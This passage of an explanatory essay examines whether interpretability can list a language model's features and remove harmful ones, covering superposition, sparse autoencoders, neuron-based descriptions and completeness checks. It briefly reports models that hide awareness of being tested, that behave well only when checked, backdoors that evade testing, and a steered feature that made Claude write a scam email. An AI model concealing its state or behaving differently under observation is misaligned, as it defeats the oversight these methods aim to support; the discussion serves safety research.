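# Listing a neural network's features and removing the harmful ones: what this can and cannot do for AI safety

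## The proposal to list a network's features and remove the harmful ones

A neural network is a large array of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, and its developers cannot simply read them off the numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules by studying the network's internals, including its features, which are the properties and concepts it represents. Some of them have hoped to make AI systems safe by listing every feature a network has learned, checking each one, and removing those that could cause harm.

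A network can cause harm through what it knows, such as virology that would help someone build a weapon, or through how it tends to behave, such as deceiving its users. Removing knowledge has had different results from removing tendencies, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, one running activation, called the residual stream, goes all the way up the stack, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

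Some of the layers are feed-forward (MLP) layers, whose hidden units are the network's neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as computing a single number from the residual stream, multiplying a fixed list of numbers by it, and adding the result back to the stream. A neuron whose number is zero therefore adds nothing, while a strongly active one moves the stream a long way in a fixed direction.

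The word "direction" is literal here. An activation of 1,000 numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic, treats each feature as one direction in this space. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and likewise for the others, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The best-known evidence for this picture comes from older systems that represent each word as a list of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction.

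The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only concepts that people understand would exclude too much, since a network that predicts protein structures may well rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has named. They loosely defined features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

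They also explain why neurons looked like a natural place to search. Anyone can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. But an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons.

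### Superposition

If every feature had its own neuron, listing the features would mean listing the neurons. Some neurons in image models do seem to respond to a single feature, such as curves or dog snouts. Language models looked much messier. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) described a network in which each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

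Elhage and colleagues propose superposition as the explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This relies partly on geometry. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. It also relies on most features being absent most of the time. For example, language models store information about people of quite modest fame, who presumably come up in well under one token in a million, so giving each of them a dimension would be wasteful.

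To see whether a network would really do this, they built one small enough to draw. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to errors on more important features.

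With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network keeps depends on sparsity. When the features are always present, the network keeps the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, and the arrows in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, and the arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

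The pentagon works when one feature is present at a time, but it can fail when two are present together. Suppose that all five arrows have length 1 and sit 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 alone is present at full strength, the network reads 1 along its own arrow, about 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow and −0.81 along the two far ones. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative b reduces the 0.31s, so the network recovers feature 1 more or less intact. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly at feature 2. The network then reads 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. This error is called interference, and it results from storing the extra features. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features coincide on only about 8% of inputs, so the extra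 storage is worth the interference.

Elhage and colleagues also measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divide the squared length of the feature's arrow by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every arrow, including its own. For the pentagon, this gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or two fifths of a dimension per feature, so the five features fill the two dimensions exactly.

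Researchers at Redwood Research and at DeepMind reproduced the paper's basic experiments before it came out. The paper presents superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, and the tidy geometry as much less certain. Whether superposition carries over is now also in dispute. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that ordinary design flaws explain the mixed-up neurons of a much-studied image model better than superposition does. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the stream at once.

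### Why a complete list might support a claim that testing cannot

Elhage and colleagues make the safety argument near the end of the 2022 paper. They wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, explains in his informal note *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) why this goal is unusual. Machine learning normally works with averages over some set of inputs, whereas "this model will never lie" is a claim about every input, including inputs unlike any the developers have tried.

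Testing a model measures its average behaviour on the kinds of input tested. If a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no deception, they can be 95% confident that the rate of deception is below about three in a million for conversations of the same sort. A service that handles a hundred million conversations a day could still deceive some 300 people daily. The tests give no bound for other sorts of conversation. Testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. Testing would miss a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, unless a tester happened to include the trigger.

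Testing a system's behavior is even less reliable if the system is deceptive, because it may behave well precisely when someone is checking. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. You can learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable.

A list of features is attractive because it is finite. Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed, and it processes even unfamiliar inputs using features and connections it already has. If researchers could establish something about all of those, the result would also cover inputs that nobody has tried. Elhage and colleagues wanted what logicians call a "universal quantifier" (the "for every" in a statement like "for every x, …") over the basic units of the network's computation. With one, researchers could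 begin to show that certain circuits (groups of connected features that together carry out a computation) do not exist. They could also hope to catch "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to test for.

This is why superposition looked like a safety problem as well as a scientific puzzle. Researchers could go through the features of a network without superposition by going through its neurons, but in a network with superposition they first have to find the directions that represent features. Once they have all the directions, they can in principle use them to unfold each activation into that of a larger imaginary network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues treat finding all the directions and unfolding the activations as equivalent, and count any method that does either as a solution to superposition. They also require a solution to hold beyond a narrow range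 of inputs, since safety claims have to hold on unfamiliar inputs too.

The idea later became known as "enumerative safety". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay critical of the approach, follows the researcher Neel Nanda in defining it as enumerating all the features in a model and inspecting them for any related to dangerous capabilities or intentions. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), people would then judge a model safe because all its features are safe and suited to the task, or unsafe because some feature is harmful or not understood.

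Elhage and colleagues make a more careful claim than that summary in a footnote to the 2022 paper. They write that a finding such as "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature" is not quite what they want, because a model that represents the world will have to represent the unsavoury things in it, including deception. They hoped to establish subtler claims, for instance that none of the features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain specified circuits. A model could then have a concept of lying as long as the concept is not connected to those circuits.

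Olah thought this approach would become possible only if researchers solved superposition and found a way to cope with the size of modern networks. He suggested that they might need to rule out only "deliberate" failures, which would help a little, but he did not know how to define those. He called the proposal a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

### From listing to removing

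Two years later Amodei was much more hopeful. He wanted a check-up for AI, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit. He also hoped that looking inside a model would let developers find out what dangerous knowledge it has and systematically block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). He wrote that he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic partly because of sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Anthropic had used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

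The two best-known teams in the field have since turned to more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had similarly moved from trying to break networks down completely to work that should affect safety immediately or within about 18 months.

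So far, these are arguments for listing features, not for removing them. Elhage and colleagues, and later Olah, wanted a list so that they could make claims about a network as it stands. Amodei's essay is also mostly about diagnosis. He compares the process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. The drug represents ordinary training. He advised developers to be very hesitant about training directly on what the scan shows, because the scan is useful only while it remains an independent check. Removing features because of what the scan shows is somewhat at odds with that advice.

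In a 2024 article, Anthropic's researchers reported that they could change Claude's behaviour by turning features up. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when they activated a feature for scam emails strongly enough. This raises the question of whether removing a feature would remove the behaviour. The article suggests that the same techniques might one day be used "to remove certain dangerous subject matter entirely", as well as to monitor and steer models. The full paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reports features for unsafe code, bias, deception, power-seeking and dangerous information, but states that the work does not show any of them to be useful for safety.

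The pentagon helps show why removing features is a separate step from listing them. Elhage and colleagues note, in a remark about searching for further features, that under superposition one cannot simply remove a direction, even when one knows that it belongs to a feature. Erasing everything along feature 1's arrow shrinks the plane to a line. The other four features then have to share that line, and features 2 and 3, which were 72 degrees apart, point the same way.

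The whole route, from a trained network to a safe one, therefore depends on five conditions:

1. The units are the right ones. The items on the list correspond to what the network computes with, whether those turn out to be neurons, directions or something else.
2. The list is complete. It includes the features that matter for safety even if they are rare, or if nobody thought to look for them.
3. Someone, or some automated process, can recognise the harmful items among what may be millions or billions of entries.
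4. Removing those items removes the harm, so that the network no longer has the knowledge or the tendency they stood for.
5. The harm does not return, whether through further training, through cleverly chosen prompts or through some other part of the network taking over the same job.

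## Building the list of features

A list of features needs a unit that researchers can count, describe and eventually switch off. Neurons are the obvious candidate because every network has a fixed number of them, but early attempts to interpret them were discouraging. In 2022 the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, published blinded experiments in which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of ordinary MLP neurons. Changing the neurons' activation function raised the share to 60%, though perhaps by hiding other features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were the wrong unit for understanding a network and looked for directions in the network's activations instead.

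Superposition is only one reason why a neuron might respond to several features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes others. For example, a network could give every feature its own direction, all at right angles, without aligning those directions with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the network had room for all of them. Someone who wanted a list with one entry per concept would still have to find the directions.

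### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder. They pick one place in the network, run a large amount of text through it and record the activations there. Then they train a second network to turn each activation into a list of strengths, most of them zero, and to rebuild the activation from that list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the calculation in two steps, which in slightly simpler notation are:

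f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by the matrix E and adds the offsets b, which gives one reading for each of m dictionary items, where m is much larger than n. The function σ sets low readings to zero, which leaves f, the list of strengths. The decoder multiplies f by the matrix D, whose m columns are the dictionary's directions, and adds the offsets c. The result, x̂, is a weighted sum of a few directions that should be close to x.

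Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in x and its counterpart in x̂. The sparsity penalty, ‖f‖₁, is the sum of the strengths in f. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity counts compared with accuracy.

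Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could rebuild the activation x = (1.2, 1.6) exactly from 1.2 of direction 1 and 1.6 of direction 2, which gives f = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and a loss of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. It could also rebuild x exactly from 2 of direction 3 alone, which gives f = (0, 0, 2) and a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. Training therefore favours the description with one item.

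That description could still be wrong. Direction 1 might stand for French and direction 2 for legal language, and the text might be a French contract. Choosing direction 3 assumes that few features are present at a time, the same condition that made the pentagon's extra storage worthwhile.

The encoder must also compute the right strengths. If it measures x along each of the three directions, it gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2, because the directions overlap. An ordinary ReLU would keep all three readings, and the decoder would return (2.4, 3.2), twice the original. Training can reduce this problem by adjusting E and b. JumpReLU, the function that He and colleagues use, sets a reading to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 1.8, only the 2 remains, and the decoder returns (1.2, 1.6).

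Penalising the sum of the strengths trains the autoencoder to understate them slightly. In the example, a strength of 1.95 instead of 2 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. He et al. avoid this by penalising the number of items with nonzero strength, written ‖f‖₀, instead.

Researchers at Alibaba trained their autoencoders on activations from the company's Qwen3 language models, recorded while the models processed educational web text. For the smallest model, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 directions, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Training uses no concept labels, so the directions come without names. A person or another model has to work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts where it is strongest.

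### From one small layer to whole models

In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a language model's single layer of 512 MLP neurons into about 4,000 features, a number they chose themselves. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the number of features as a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers see the model. By May 2024, the company had built lists of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The same year, OpenAI researchers built a list of 16 million features for a layer of GPT-4.

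Since then, public releases have mostly covered more models and more layers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest, and Llama Scope covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope followed. By 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries, also listed ones for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes how the company collected activations, the data used to train a dictionary, from a model with a trillion parameters.

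One newer method doesn't build a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped to reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor can use the method to describe any activation, but because there is no list to search, it is less suited to showing that a network lacks some feature.

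### Transcoders and weight decomposition

A sparse autoencoder lists what is present at one point in a network, but not the steps that put it there. A transcoder is a variant designed to capture those steps. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains that it usually learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each item has a reading direction, e, and a writing direction. The item's strength is max(0, x·e + c), where x is the input activation and c is an offset, and the transcoder adds the writing direction, multiplied by this strength, to its output. Items in a per-layer transcoder write to one layer's output, while those in a cross-layer transcoder write to several. Researchers can then trace how one item feeds another. However, a transcoder is a stand-in for the layer and works differently inside. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues,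 2026) points out that this makes it hard to know which of the real weights to edit, or how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Both are serious drawbacks for a developer who wants to remove something.

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, split up the weights themselves. They build on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Each component is a matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction, much as a neuron does, but the method chooses both directions. A helper network estimates which components matter for a given token. The method then weakens or removes the others in many combinations, including some that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible, and adjusts the components until the output barely changes. On a four-layer language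 model with 67 million parameters, this gave 38,912 components. About 10,000 of them did anything, and an average token needed 205. Keeping only the components that mattered raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The decomposition held up fairly well against 20 steps of the damage-seeking search but failed badly at 160. In a post read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team judged the approach more or less ready for models that people care about.

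### The case for reading neurons directly

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Part of their case concerns the sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in most recent language models are gated, which means that each one takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The neuron then adds a × w to the stream. The lists g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first reading, g·x, acts as a gate. If g·x is 3 and u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron adds the exact opposite vector. If g·x is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u·x. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) note in *GLUScope* that the two readings have four possible combinations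 of sign, which have quite different functions in some neurons. Lumping the combinations together makes such a neuron look more confusing than it is.

Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes also helps. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) did this in 12 language models and found that many neurons mostly strengthen or weaken something already in the stream. Strengthening is most common in the early-middle layers, and weakening becomes more common later. Many neurons also seem to read the same concept through both g and u, along nearly unrelated directions, possibly as a double check.

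Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Those studies used different models and weaker tools, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not show that the networks themselves changed.

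Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that it combined unrelated things. A researcher listing features can look for the connection between such concepts, whereas if superposition had put two concepts in the same neuron arbitrarily, knowing one would not help in guessing the other.

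The essay's best-controlled evidence comes from image models. When Cammarata and Olah first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since trained it with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Cammarata says the evidence for language models is looser because the percentage depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

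### How Goodfire tested its descriptions

A neuron's description is only useful if it predicts what the neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. The researchers gave the description to another model, the judge, and tried three tasks:

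- **Detection.** The judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Telling apart two passages on closely related subjects would presumably be harder.
- **Simulation.** The judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting the estimates in its place undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This applies to text where the neuron is strongly active.
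- **Writing text.** The judge wrote passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive for safety, because a description that only summarised familiar examples would be unlikely to produce more extreme ones.

Tigges and colleagues also studied each neuron's role by tracing which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output, then grouping the cases that work in the same way. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

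All of this works best when a neuron fires strongly, so the effect of weak activations matters. The team set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That figure is an average over ordinary text, but a safety claim must also cover unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

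### Reading what a neuron writes

Much past work described a neuron by the texts that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also look at the neuron's output. This output is always a multiple of a fixed vector w, so translating w into words shows roughly what the neuron contributes whenever it fires.

They do the translation with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input of a calculation changes each output. To build the lens for a given layer, researchers measure how small changes to the residual stream there affect the final layer, and average the tables over many positions in many texts. Multiplying w by the averaged table carries it forward to the final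 layer, where the model's output weights convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as the translation, which is only approximate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average, and they offer an improved lens that mostly discards those positions.

A neuron can look incoherent if researchers consider only when it fires and not what it outputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires in two otherwise unrelated contexts but adds the name "John" in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes a list of features more manageable, because researchers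 can compare neurons from different layers without working out separately what outputs mean in each one.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders more directly. They found that neurons are just as sparse a set of units, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause particular behaviours. If the result holds up, sparsity, one of the main reasons for training sparse autoencoders, is no longer a reason to prefer them to neurons.

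### Objections to using neurons

The most direct reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is about sparsity. It takes Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a budget and measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. In the model Goodfire tested, the share under Goodfire's own rule rises from about 8% to about 18% when the count includes an always-active expert that Goodfire had left alone. These results suggest that following a whole computation neuron by neuron gets harder as models grow. They don't show that individual neurons are hard to describe, and a test of the 90% figure is still to come.

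Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue for learned features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The paper came out two months before Cammarata's essay, so it is not a reply to it. They want a description of a network that holds in every context, just as one can read a line of a computer program without knowing what the user will type. They think neurons cannot provide this, because each one contributes to several features and its contribution depends on context. Goodfire would presumably answer that there are few contexts and that one can list those too.

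Turner and colleagues also identify a problem that learned features do not solve. Even with a perfect list, the features must share a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. Anthropic had earlier found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Someone checking whether a deception feature feeds into a circuit could therefore find a strong connection that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

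Learned features have had some practical success. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make four models resist 13 jailbreak attacks. Adjusting selected dictionary items gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than the standard method of adding one direction to the activations. Their method also amounts to adding one fixed vector, because the decoder only sums directions, so the gain must come from using the dictionary to choose a better vector. They compared dictionary items with ordinary steering directions but not with neurons, so the result does not show whether dictionary items or neurons make the better list.

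Older evidence from image models also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. If Cammarata is right that the design of older image models made their neurons messy, this result may not apply to current models.

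In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who also worked on the weight decomposition, takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This is because the stream needs compression much more, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The weight decomposition lends this some support. The four-layer model has 12,288 MLP neurons, but the method found fewer than 10,000 working components, including those in the attention layers. If Linsefors is right, researchers could list the neurons as they are but would still need a dictionary for the stream.

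A more basic objection to listing either neurons or dictionary features is that both lists rely on each direction having a stable meaning, so that more of a direction means more of the same thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These vectors were found by deliberate search, and the directions that a network uses by itself may have more stable meanings. Still, a description that fits a direction at ordinary strength might fail at an unusual strength or in an unusual combination with other directions.

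### A fixed list or an adjustable one

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all, and researchers have produced automated descriptions of all of them. Counting each neuron's two poles separately doubles the list to 917,504. If Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B applied here too, between 18,000 and 37,000 poles would remain unexplained. That is a lot, but the developers would know which ones they were.

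Researchers have to choose a dictionary's size, because nothing about the network determines the right one. He and colleagues trained a dictionary for each of three locations in each of the 28 layers of their smallest model. With 16,000 entries per dictionary, the whole list has about 1.4 million entries, and with 65,000 it has about 5.5 million. Too small a dictionary can miss features, while a larger one can split a single feature into several.

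This makes neurons look much better on completeness, the second of the five conditions. But a complete list of neurons covers only some of the network's parts, since attention layers also write to the residual stream. The developers want a list of the properties that the network represents, rather than its parts, and a property may involve many neurons. Llama-3.1-8B's neurons form about 105 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. If hundreds of neurons each contributed a little to a deceptive plan, all of their descriptions could be accurate without any of them looking harmful.

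## Checking whether the list is complete

Reconstruction error is a built-in test of a dictionary's completeness. If the list held every feature and the encoder got every strength right, this error would be zero. So far it has been large. Anthropic built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

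### How much the missing part matters

The missing part could be unimportant noise. To test this, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. They often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares this damage with the damage from erasing the activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The largest has 98,304 items and recovers 98% of the loss.

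The percentage of loss recovered can make a list of features look more complete than it is, because the baseline is a model badly damaged by erasing an activation. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 3.0, rises to 13.0 when researchers erase the activation, and is 3.2 when they replace the activation with its reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 98% of the loss, yet a developer might need far more computing power to train a model to a loss of 3.0 than to 3.2.

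Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore converted the damage into training compute. Inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on dictionaries, basically agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly large. Neel Nanda thought the conversion was hard to do well and guessed that dictionaries could be useful despite their errors. He may well be right about their use for finding some of a model's features, but anyone who wants to show that a feature is absent has to worry about what the dictionary leaves out.

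### What the error contains

If the error consisted only of features that the dictionary had not learned, a large enough dictionary would remove it. To look for signs of this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers.

When a dictionary is missing a direction, the error it leaves can be a linear function of the activation. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs the activation (3, 2) as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 2). A linear map that drops the first number and keeps the second predicts this error perfectly for every activation. Error that no linear map can predict is harder to explain as a missing direction.

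Engels and colleagues took about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted the map on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The remainder, which they call nonlinear error, is more worrying for anyone who hopes to complete the list by making it longer, because in the middle layers of the Gemma models it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active items per token stayed fixed. It shrank slightly in some other layers. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

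They then trained new autoencoders on the two parts of the error separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its items were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, and I don't take them as proof that the nonlinear part contains no features.

Restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. A more powerful encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

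Reconstruction error is also a poor way to detect that a rare feature is missing. If a feature is present on one token in a million and the dictionary reconstructs nothing on those tokens, the unexplained share of the variance would rise by only about 0.0001 percentage points. A dictionary could explain 99.99% of the variance and still lack the feature that a safety reviewer most needed to see.

### Looking for concepts the model knows

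Researchers can instead pick concepts that the model certainly knows and look for them on the list. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all 32 London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them. But in the 34-million-item dictionary, Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Larger dictionaries fill some gaps. For example, Anthropic's larger dictionaries had items for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Engels and colleagues note that whether a dictionary learns a given element, city, animal or food depends predictably on how often it occurs in the text. The gaps are therefore likely to be worst for rare concepts, and details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous are presumably rarer in ordinary text than London boroughs such as Hackney or Camden.

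A dictionary's total size also overstates how much it covers. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the items in Anthropic's smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million items that did fire. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many items that fired.

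The three dictionaries in the boroughs check all cover a single layer, so the missing boroughs might have features elsewhere in the network. The check also works only for concepts somebody thinks to look up, but one of the original hopes for a complete list was to find problems nobody had thought of.

### Splitting and absorption

Many of the extra items in a larger dictionary are finer versions of items in a smaller one. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, one small dictionary had a single item for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate items for tokens that start with "l" and tokens that start with "L" in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They don't consider such splits much of a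 problem, because both pieces are easy to identify. But a developer who wanted to remove the whole concept would still have to find all the pieces.

Chanin and colleagues found a more serious problem while studying how well dictionary items detect a word's first letter. In another dictionary for the same model, item 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. Item 1085 fired instead, which responded to variants of "short" and looked like an entry for that one word.

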